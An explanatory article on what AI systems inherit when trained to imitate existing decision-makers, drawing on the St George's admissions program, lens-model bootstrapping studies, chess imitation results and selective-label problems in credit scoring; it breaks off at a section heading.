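# What AI systems inherit when they are trained to imitate existing decision procedures

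## Training a system on decisions already made

Imitation learning means training a system to choose the action that a demonstrator chose in the same situation. The demonstrator, here called the "incumbent procedure" or just "incumbent", may be a loan officer, a clinician, a driver, a written rule or an older model. Organisations copy incumbents because the organisations already hold records of many past decisions, and because skilled people often cannot put into words the rules they follow. But a copy can inherit the incumbent's faults along with its skill, as a London medical school found in the 1980s.

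### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the first sorting of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written applications, and around 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so most of the selection happened before the interview. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to imitate this, and adjusted them until the program's results matched theirs. In 1979 the program and the human assessors graded the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors,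 and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race. As Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, explained, the program deduced it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could cost an applicant 15 points, and women lost three on average. One of the school's senior lecturers saw the effect on a screen in November 1986. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking an administrator to enter the same applicant twice. As a white man the applicant scored 19 and would have got an interview; as a non-white woman the score was 37, which meant rejection. (High scores were bad on Collier's account, whereas IEEE Spectrum describes points taken off, but the gap of 18 is exactly what the two penalties add up to.)

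Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination in Britain. The Commission found the school guilty of discrimination, and as many as 60 applicants a year, out of about 2,000, may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. *St. George's Medical School* (1988), in the parliamentary record Hansard, dates the Commission's report to 25 February 1988 and notes that the school accepted the finding.

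The program at St George's worked very well as a copy of the admissions panel. *A Blot on the Profession* describes it as "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". Fidelity usually means how closely a copy reproduces the original's decisions, regardless of how good those decisions are. At St George's, high fidelity was itself the fault, because the closer Franglen brought the program to the panel's treatment of applicants with foreign names, the more exactly it discriminated. When staff asked why the rules gave weight to names and birthplaces, Franglen defended them by saying, correctly, that they came from data on earlier admissions, but those admissions were the source of the bias.

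Administrators could hardly have detected the discrimination from the agreement figure. The sixty applicants wrongly refused interviews were 3% of 2,000. If the school had a fixed number of interviews, each wrongful refusal gave someone else a place, so the discrimination changed about 6% of decisions. The school had already accepted a mismatch of 5 to 10% between the program and the panel. A fairer program might have matched the panel about as well, or slightly less well, so the agreement figure alone would have given administrators no reason to prefer it. This arithmetic is rough because Lowry and Macpherson call the 90 to 95% a correlation with the panel's gradings, while IEEE Spectrum calls it a rate of agreement.

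### What the training target records

Franglen did by hand what supervised learning now does automatically. In supervised learning, a program receives many examples, each pairing an input with a desired output, called the label. It adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs are close to the labels. Developers hope it will then also produce good outputs for new inputs.

Much depends on whether the labels record decisions or outcomes. A decision label records what the existing decision-maker chose, such as "loan refused", while an outcome label records what happened afterwards, such as "loan repaid". Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan make this distinction in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. They distinguish software that replicates people's past judgments from software that predicts some result of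 interest, and both from software that applies rules people have already written down.

Many systems that seem to predict facts turn out on inspection to imitate somebody's judgment. This can happen when people can't measure what they care about, as is often the case, and use a proxy label, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The *Introduction* to the same textbook gives examples that include arrests as a proxy for crimes and performance reviews as a proxy for being a good employee. A performance review is a manager's opinion, even if it looks like an outcome, so a model that predicts reviews is imitating managers.

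The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on recorded actions. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe modern large-scale robot control as resting mainly on behaviour cloning and imitation learning. The system takes in a situation $s$, such as an application form or a camera image, and assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each possible action $a$. With $N$ recorded decisions, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

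$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

the average negative log-probability of the action that the demonstrator took. If a loan officer refused an applicant and the model had given refusal a probability of 0.9, that record contributes 0.11. Had the model given refusal only 0.1, the record would contribute 2.30.

*A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) splits the expected loss from imitating an expert into two parts. The first is the expert's entropy, which is how unpredictable the expert remains even to someone who knows the expert's habits perfectly. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the expert's. Training can reduce only the divergence, which reaches zero when the model behaves exactly like the expert, regardless of whether the expert's decisions, such as refusals, were wise.

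Suppose loan officers refuse 80% of a certain type of applicant, although most of these people would have repaid. A model reaches the lowest possible average cross-entropy loss on these applicants, 0.50, only by refusing them with probability 0.8. A model that refused with probability 0.2 would make better lending decisions but have a loss of 1.33, so behaviour cloning would train it to refuse more often, as the officers do. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the method's assumption that the expert acts optimally, but neither the data nor the loss provides a way to check it.

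When the demonstrator is itself a model, training on its outputs is usually called distillation, with the demonstrator as the teacher and the model being trained as the student. The student typically learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns, which *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) contrasts with hard labels that name a single right answer. If the teacher rates an image as 70% likely to be a wolf and 25% likely to be a dog, the student gets information about how similar the two look. A common measure of fidelity is the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same top answer. In the experiments in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), that share was always below 100%, even though the students were trained to copy their teachers.

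Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data, preferences or rewards. A lender could first train a model to imitate its loan officers' decisions and later fine-tune it on repayments, and the resulting model might then reflect both.

### One loan application, three targets

Suppose a nurse applies for a loan. The lender's existing scoring model estimates an 8% chance of default, a loan officer approves the application, and a year later the nurse stops paying. The lender could use records like this one to train a new model to predict at least three things: the existing model's estimate, the loan officer's decision, or whether the borrower repays.

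| Training target | Label in this record | What the new model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's decision | Approved | What an officer would do with such an application |
| The outcome | Defaulted | What such a borrower would do after approval |
| The older model's score | 8% | What the older model would estimate |

Because the officer approved the nurse's loan and the nurse later defaulted, the record is an example of a good application if the label is the officer's decision, but a bad one if the label is the outcome. A system trained to imitate the older model's scores would learn to treat the nurse as a fairly safe risk regardless of the default. If the lender did not want to wait a year for the outcome, it might use "missed a payment in the first three months" as a proxy label, and the same loan could then count as a success. If the officer had refused the loan, the record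 would still include the decision and the older model's score but not the outcome, a gap known as selective labels.

Real lenders hold records of this kind. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, requires the company to keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, and the default history of any loan made. The settlement also contains an allegation that closely resembles the St George's case. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could overrule its models' recommendations with no written policy on exceptions, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest later designed a model for new student loans "in part or in whole" to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, and that it failed to test its models for unequal effects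 on different groups. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million.

### What a copy can inherit

The St George's program inherited a prejudice, which is the best-known kind of inheritance. There are others, and they call for different remedies.

- Systematic error: the incumbent errs in the same direction on the same sort of case, as the panel did with foreign names (though "bias in, bias out" is too simple as a general law).
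- Blind spots: on some kinds of case the incumbent produced no evidence, so its records cannot show whether it was right, as with borrowers it always refused.
- A definition of the goal: the copy pursues whatever quantity the old records treated as success, for example low medical costs where the real concern was illness.
- Actions without their reasons: a log shows that the driver braked and leaves out why, and the copy may attach the braking to the wrong cue.
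- Safety margins: careful operators keep a distance from failure beyond what the stated rule requires, and a copy may pick up or lose that distance without anyone having written it down.

### Why agreement with the incumbent cannot expose these flaws

Developers normally test a model on examples they held back from training. When the labels are past decisions, the labels on those examples also come from the existing procedure. If that procedure decided 10 of 100 test applications wrongly, a perfect copy would match all 100 labels but decide only 90 applications correctly. A system that decided every application correctly would match only 90 labels, and the test would count the other 10 decisions as mistakes.

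Testing on held-back records misses the other flaws in much the same way. If the incumbent always refused a certain type of borrower, a copy that does the same gets full marks, whether or not those people would have repaid. If the old records counted cost as need, the test set does too. A copy that decides for the wrong reasons is even harder to detect, because cues that went together in the training records usually go together in the held-back ones. Barocas and his co-authors give the example of an essay grader that rewards sophisticated vocabulary. It may match human graders quite well, since good writers tend to use such words, but it never checks whether the essay makes sense. Missing safety margins are also hard to detect, because a cautious operator rarely gets close to failure and the logs therefore contain few situations in which the margin would matter.

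Hara and Hino (2026) formalized the general point as a theorem in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*. Their model has a true rule, a teacher that approximates it, and a student that learns from the teacher. The true rule depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent, and a single number controls how strongly. Hara and Hino proved that as this number grows, the student's error measured against the teacher stays exactly the same, while its error measured against the truth keeps rising. Someone who tracked only the error against the teacher could not tell a nearly sound teacher from a badly deficient one.

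Part of their analysis needs no special model. Write $t_0$ for the truth, $t$ for the teacher and $s$ for the student, and let each error $E$ be half the average squared difference between two of them. Then

$$E_{t_0 s} - E_{ts} = E_{t_0 t} + \mathbb{E}\big[(t_0 - t)(t - s)\big].$$

The left side is how much testing against the teacher understates the student's true error. When the student copies perfectly, $t - s$ is zero, so the last term disappears and the understatement equals the teacher's own error. The theorem concerns small, idealised networks, so its exact curves may not apply to large systems. The reason behind it seems likely to apply, because the training signal never includes the missing factor and imitation therefore cannot recover it.

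Experiments in robotics, where researchers can check success directly, show that imitation error and performance can be only loosely connected. Park and Levine trained imitators on scripted demonstrations of simulated robot-arm tasks. In two of the tasks, the loss on held-out demonstrations kept rising while the robots' performance generally did not drop, and the imitator with the lowest held-out loss performed substantially worse than the final one. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) describes imitators of a control system for a nuclear power plant. Designs with similar imitation losses differed by up to 6 percentage points in how often they stayed within feasible limits, and even the best broke those limits on 2 to 5% of runs when controlling the plant alone.

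## Random error and systematic error: what copying removes and what it keeps

Franglen hoped that his program at St George's would remove inconsistencies between assessors, and it must have done so, because a program gives the same form the same score every time. The penalties for foreign names and for women remained because the assessors had applied them regularly enough for his rules to reproduce them. Copying a decision-maker tends to remove random error, which would vary if the same judgment were made on another day, and to keep systematic error, which would not, so a copy can be better than the original and still have its worst biases.

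Suppose every assessor's score for an applicant is off by a shared amount $b$, plus a personal error of typical size $\sigma$ that is independent of everyone else's. The average of $n$ assessors' scores then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $b = 3$ points (the average penalty for women at St George's) and $\sigma = 6$, a single assessor's expected squared error is 45. Averaging 29 assessors reduces it to about 10, but adding more assessors can't bring it below 9. Fitting a model to many decisions by one person works in much the same way, but averages over occasions instead of people.

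### The lens model equation

Psychologists worked out a more exact account in the 1960s. They studied judges, meaning anyone who predicts an outcome from a set of cues, such as a clinician who reads test scores. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the "lens model" equation in this form:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

All the terms are correlations, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

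- $r_a$, or achievement, is the correlation between the judge's predictions and what really happened.
- $R_e$ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum of the same cues, fitted to the judge's predictions, reproduces those predictions.
- $G$ is the correlation between these two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weights the evidence roughly as the outcome warrants.
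- $C$ is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained in the outcome and in the judge's predictions. It is positive when the judge knows something useful that a weighted sum of the cues does not capture.

A model of the judge is the weighted sum fitted to the judge's predictions. Since the cues determine its output completely, its $R_s$ is 1 and the last term is zero. The model's correlation with the outcome is therefore $G R_e$.

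A judge with $G = 0.8$, $R_e = 0.6$, $R_s = 0.7$ and no unmodelled knowledge has an achievement of $0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.7$, or about 0.34. The model of the judge scores 0.48, and ideal weights would score 0.60. Replacing the judge with the model recovers the 0.14 lost to inconsistency. The remaining gap of 0.12 comes from the judge's settled weighting of the evidence, which the model inherits. Collecting more of the judge's decisions would not close this gap, because they all reflect the same weighting.

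An $R_s$ below 1 can come from inconsistency, or from a judge reliably following a more complicated rule that is hard to reproduce with a weighted sum, such as "worry about a high score on this scale only if that one is low".

### Goldberg's clinicians

Goldberg tested the idea on a task that clinicians thought needed complicated rules of this kind. He used personality-test profiles, each with 11 scores, from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. About half the patients had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to the ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared both the ratings and the model's scores with the diagnoses.

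The average clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's output 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 models did better than the clinician they copied. Even when Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, the models were more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

The average gain was only 0.03, and the equation helps to explain why. With Goldberg's average values ($G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$, $C = 0.08$), imperfect predictability lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 0.07. But they regained nearly 0.05 by reading the profiles in ways that a weighted sum could not express, and the models lost this contribution. At one of the seven sites the clinicians clearly beat their models, by 0.20 to 0.13. The best weights for the whole set of patients would have reached 0.46, so the average model inherited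 a shortfall of 0.15, about five times the gain from modelling.

Goldberg also averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each profile. This pooled judge scored 0.35, better than the typical model, and modelling the pooled judge brought no further improvement (0.33). Pooling raised $R_s$ from 0.77 to 0.89, but $G$ rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. Averaging thus removed much of the noise but did little to correct how the clinicians weighted the scores.

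### Admissions committees and random weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes a similar comparison that Robyn Dawes made in 1971 for graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. In 1969 the faculty rated how well the 111 students admitted between 1964 and 1967 had turned out. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's, while those of a model of the committee correlated 0.25. An equally weighted combination of test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.48.

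The committee's figure is shaky. Its rating scale had changed from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the students, and with so few the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56. The case for "bootstrapping", as psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of the judge, rests more on the agreement between several studies. Dawes lists five, with these correlations between prediction and outcome:

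| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from test profiles | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
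| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The models beat the judges in every row. The usual explanation was that a model extracts the judge's sound policy from erratic behaviour. The results for random weights cast doubt on this. For each task, Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, fixing only whether each cue should count for or against. The average random set did better than the models of the judges in three of the five tasks and came within 0.01 in a fourth. So most of the benefit seems to have come from applying sensible cues consistently. Equal weights beat the models of the judges every time, which suggests that the judges' views on how much each cue should count made the models less accurate. The judges' knowledge of which cues to look at, and whether each should count for or against, was the part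 worth inheriting.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers the financial ratios of 60 firms and asked them to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and the models of them were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they imitated. A badly specified model can evidently lose more accuracy by failing to capture the judge's skill than it gains by being consistent.

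Later reviews mostly support bootstrapping. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined lens model studies and found that models of judges did better on average than the judges themselves, especially when there was an objective outcome to predict. They found no clear evidence that the judges' expertise mattered. Another meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered the terms of the lens model equation for 259 task environments from 78 papers. Overall accuracy differed little between laboratory and field studies, although its components did.

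### What the judge knows and the model cannot see

One objection is that experts know things the model doesn't capture. The term $C$ in the equation represents this knowledge. In the worked example, the judge would match the model if $C$ were about 0.25 and beat it if $C$ were higher. Goldberg's clinicians had little chance to show such knowledge because they saw only the profiles. A clinician who has met the patient might well do better.

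Bail hearings are a harder test, since the judge sees the defendant and hears the lawyers, while a model has only the case file. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied several hundred thousand bail decisions in New York City. They trained one model to predict how defendants would behave and another to predict whether the judge would release them. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release, and this "predicted judge" outperformed the real ones. So judges' departures from their usual pattern, whether prompted by something they noticed in court or by their mood that day, did more harm than good on average. Private information may still have helped in some cases, and the comparison relies on assumptions about what detained defendants would have done if released.

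The predicted judge still makes any mistakes that the real judges made regularly. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalyzed the New York data with a test for such mistakes, developed by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The test assumes that a judge makes accurate predictions from the case file and from information only the judge has, then checks whether such a judge could have made the recorded decisions. If not, the real judge must be making systematic errors. Rambachan himself estimated that at least a fifth of the New York judges made such errors.

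A model can also use some of experts' observations as inputs. Dawes cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features the doctors had coded did predict survival. The doctors could see the relevant signs but could not combine them well, and a model trained to copy their severity ratings would have inherited that weakness.

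### A chess program that outplayed its examples

The judges in these studies made single predictions, and the models were weighted sums. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a similar effect in neural networks that play whole games of chess. They trained the networks to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The records included each game's result, but the networks received no reward for winning and no information about which moves were good.

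Whether such a copy can beat the players it learned from depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how it picks a move. At temperature 1, the network plays each move with the probability it has learned. If 40% of players would find the best move in some position, the network plays it 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that when each player is equally likely to have supplied each example, a perfect copy at temperature 1 cannot beat the best player, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Near temperature 0, the network always plays the most probable move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players. If the other 60% of players are split among several blunders, each less common than the best move, the network always plays the best move.

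At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The improvement was concentrated in a minority of positions. Zhang and colleagues compared low-temperature moves with those the same network would have made at temperature 1. The low-temperature moves raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players usually play reasonable moves but sometimes blunder, with different players blundering in different positions.

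The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player with noise added, but that a 1500 player is not a noisy 2000 player. Consistent with this, the moves in their data became less varied as the rating limit rose. But three networks are weak evidence for a general rule, and Zhang and colleagues could measure variety only in positions that recur often, which excludes most of the middle game. They also note that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

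Zhang and colleagues also proved that a copy can outperform even a single expert if the expert's errors are random and the copy picks its most probable action. Goldberg's models improved on individual clinicians for a similar reason.

### Errors that everyone makes

In all these cases the copy improved on its source because the errors differed between people or between occasions. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information and so weight it wrongly, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

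Taking a vote can make a shared error worse. In the earlier lending example, a copy that reproduces the officers' probabilities refuses 80% of a group of mostly sound applicants, but one that always takes the most probable decision refuses them all. The second copy discards the officers' occasional approvals as random error, although most of them were correct.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested how much error averaging can remove when experts make different mistakes. They invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each had some of the facts wrong, and trained a small language model on their writing. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. The wrong answers about any given fact varied widely, so the correct answer was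 usually the most common one even though most experts were wrong. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. They argue that a copy can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because most examples on each topic then come from people who know it. In their experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts who mostly kept to their own fields. But the simulation, as they describe it, corrupted each expert's facts separately, so it supports the argument about specialists without directly testing whether a copy can overcome a falsehood that most of its sources believe.

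A copy can also combine what different people know. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts, where no single expert knew both. A model answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. So imitation without a reward or other correcting signal is limited by errors that the demonstrators share, but not by errors that cancel out or by gaps that other demonstrators can fill. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, overstate this limit when they write that the quality of the demonstrations sets a ceiling on such imitation.

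A developer can try to identify the better demonstrators and train mainly on their demonstrations instead of averaging, but this also depends on variety among the demonstrators. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a system that first estimates how skilled each demonstrator is. When skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, its estimates were off by less than 0.004. When all the demonstrators were weak, between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors rose to around 0.1 on most tasks, which is as large as the skill levels being estimated. The system rated demonstrations too highly, and only 43 to 78% of those it classed as good were good. A second stage of training, in which the system could act and learn from the results, corrected most of these mistakes.

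Experts may therefore agree because they are right or because they share a bias. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. When workers would almost certainly have dismissed a report, the paper's method treats dismissal as the true outcome, on the assumption that consistent experts are probably right. The paper leaves for later work the case in which experts are consistent because they share misconceptions or biases. The hotline's records alone could not settle whether the workers were right or shared a bias, because they show what happened to a child only when a worker decided to investigate.

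## Cases the old procedure never tried: selective labels and refused borrowers

Lenders, like the hotline, have selective labels, because they find out whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same gap in bail records. Even a model trained on repayments still depends on the loan officers' judgment, because the officers determine which repayments are in its training data.

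Let $X$ be what the lender recorded about an applicant. Let $Y$ be 1 if the applicant would default on a loan and 0 otherwise, and let $A$ be 1 if the lender approved the application and 0 if it refused. To judge new applicants, the lender needs $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the chance that someone with those features would default. As De-Arteaga and colleagues explain, a model trained on observed outcomes instead estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, A=1)$, the chance of default among people the incumbent approved. The two are related by

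$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X) = P(Y{=}1 \mid X, A{=}1)\,P(A{=}1 \mid X) + P(Y{=}1 \mid X, A{=}0)\,P(A{=}0 \mid X).$$

The lender can estimate everything on the right except $P(Y{=}1 \mid X, A{=}0)$, the default rate that refused applicants would have had.

Refused applications, whose outcomes are unknown, can be most of the total. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of Lending Club, an American loan platform, with 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 refused applications. Of the issued loans, 8,644 (16%) ended in default. Without further assumptions, the records are compatible with a default rate for all applications anywhere from 2%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if every one would have defaulted.

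### Why the lender refused

How much a lender can infer about the people it refused depends on its reasons for refusing them. Statisticians call labels "missing at random" given the recorded features when

$$P(A \mid X, Y) = P(A \mid X).$$

If the lender followed a scorecard (a model that estimates the risk of default) exactly and recorded everything the scorecard used, then among applicants with identical files, approval was unrelated to whether they would repay. Approved applicants are then a fair guide to refused applicants with the same features.

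But there may be no approved applicants with the same features. Banasik and Crook give the example of a lender that refuses everyone who is unemployed (*Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, 2007). Its repayment records contain only people with jobs, so they cannot show how much unemployment affects repayment. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the standard corrections assume every kind of case had some chance of acceptance, an assumption that often fails when people make the decisions. For kinds of applicants who were never accepted, a model can only extrapolate, by assuming that patterns among approved applicants also hold for them.

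Labels are "missing not at random" when something outside the record affected both approval and repayment. A common cause is a manual override. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, but a loan officer knows that 20 of them have a court judgment for unpaid debt, and refuses those 20. Half of them would have defaulted, compared with 10% of the other 80. The records show 8 defaults among 80 loans, so a model estimates a risk of 10% for anyone with such a file, while the true figure for the 100 is 18%. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. (The error can also favour a group, because if officers hold its members to a stricter standard, those they approve will look unusually reliable.)

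One possible remedy is a "shadow variable", a feature that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on approval. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) looked for one in 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had approved 4,000 of them. An earlier analysis co-written by Bücker had used the number of months at the current address. That feature had almost no connection with approval, but it also barely predicted repayment. Only the credit bureau score predicted repayment strongly enough to meet the usual standard, and it was among the features most closely tied to approval. A much larger set of Lending Club applications gave the same result. The problem is probably general, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any feature that predicts it well.

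### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with guesses, a practice known as reject inference. The main methods are as follows.

- Counting all as bad: the lender treats every refused applicant as a defaulter.
- Cut-off labelling: a model trained on approved applicants scores the refused ones, and the lender labels those above a chosen risk as bad and the rest as good.
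- Parcelling: the lender sorts refused applicants into bands by score and labels a share of each band as bad at random. If 20% of approved applicants in a band defaulted, the lender might assume 30% for the refused.
- Reweighting: approved applicants who resemble refused ones count for more in training. If the lender approved a quarter of such people, each of them counts four times.
- Heckman-type models: these fit one equation for approval and another for default, each with an error term for influences outside the record. If the two error terms are correlated, the model uses the correlation to adjust its estimates.
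- Self-learning: a model labels the refused applicants it is most confident about, adds them to its training data, retrains and repeats.

None of the methods for handling refused applicants adds observed outcomes for them. Counting them all as bad treats each refusal as a default, so the new model partly learns to imitate the old refusals. Cut-off labelling and self-learning rely on the model's own extrapolations and can reinforce its mistakes. Reweighting assumes that labels are missing at random. Heckman-type models are designed for labels that are not missing at random, but Banasik and Crook show that they help only if approval depended on something that affects default and that the default model leaves out.

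Testing them properly requires a lender that has approved people it would normally refuse. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If two defaulters have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three repayers have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Only the order matters, so a model that halved all its risk estimates would keep the same AUC while badly understating losses.

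### A lender that approved loans at random

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from such a lender, Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. The data cover 39,579 approved applications, 18,047 refused ones and another 1,967 approved at random. Of the ordinary approved borrowers, 39% went bad, meaning they fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 66% of those approved at random. Monedo had historically approved 20 to 40% of applicants, so these rates imply that roughly 73 to 84% of those it refused would have gone bad.

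Kozodoi and colleagues first ran a simulation in which they knew every applicant's true outcome. In each of 500 rounds, a scorecard approved some of a new batch of artificial applicants and was then retrained on the repayment records of everyone approved so far. The researchers measured the default rate among the applicants the scorecard rated safest. The rate was about 1.4% when they tested the scorecard on previously approved applicants and 21% when they tested it on a sample of all applicants, so a lender relying on the first figure would have expected only a fifteenth of its actual defaults.

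Some of those defaults were unavoidable. A scorecard trained on the outcomes of all applicants, including refused ones, had a bad rate about 6 percentage points lower than the ordinary scorecard's. That difference is the harm selective labels did to training. They distorted the evaluation by more, about 20 points.

For the real data, Kozodoi and colleagues trained scorecards with different corrections and tested them on the random sample. The last column below is the bad rate among the applicants each scorecard would approve, averaged over approval rates of 20 to 40%.

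| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad rate among approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model (bivariate probit) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Cut-off labelling | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman-type model (two-step) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Cautious self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

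Kozodoi and colleagues tried nine ways to correct for refused applicants. Across four performance measures, five of them had a worse average rank than ignoring those applicants. Counting every refused applicant as bad did worst, even though most of them probably would have defaulted.

The best result came from their own version of self-learning. It sets aside the refused applicants who least resemble approved ones, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who most resemble approved ones, because they add little. A simple model then labels some of the rest, marking more as bad risks than good, and a more powerful model learns from the enlarged data. This method produced about 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000 approvals than ignoring refused applicants did. Three of the authors worked at Monedo at the time, and the real-data test covers only that lender, so the gain may be different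 at other lenders. In their simulations, a Heckman-type model outperformed self-learning once overrides affected more than about a fifth of decisions.

Better evaluation helped more. The evaluation method randomly assigns each refused applicant an outcome, using the default probability from an existing scorecard, then measures the new scorecard's performance on approved and refused applicants together. It averages the results over many repetitions. Testing on approved applicants alone typically misjudged a scorecard's AUC by 0.123, and the new method reduced this error to 0.011. The default probabilities come from a scorecard with the same blind spots, but in the simulations even quite poor probabilities gave better estimates than leaving out refused applicants.

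Such errors can lead a lender to choose the wrong model. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues trained many scorecards with different settings and ranked them by AUC, once on approved applicants and once on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so choosing the scorecard that did best on approved applicants would have been about as good as picking one at random.

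Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that their training method would add $2.97 to the profit on an average $375 loan, and that better evaluation would add $29.27 by helping the lender choose how many applicants to approve. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their statement that the gain from evaluation peaks at 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on such a loan. On either figure, the gain from evaluation is several times the gain from training. The estimates also use typical American loan terms instead of Monedo's own.

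### The earlier British studies

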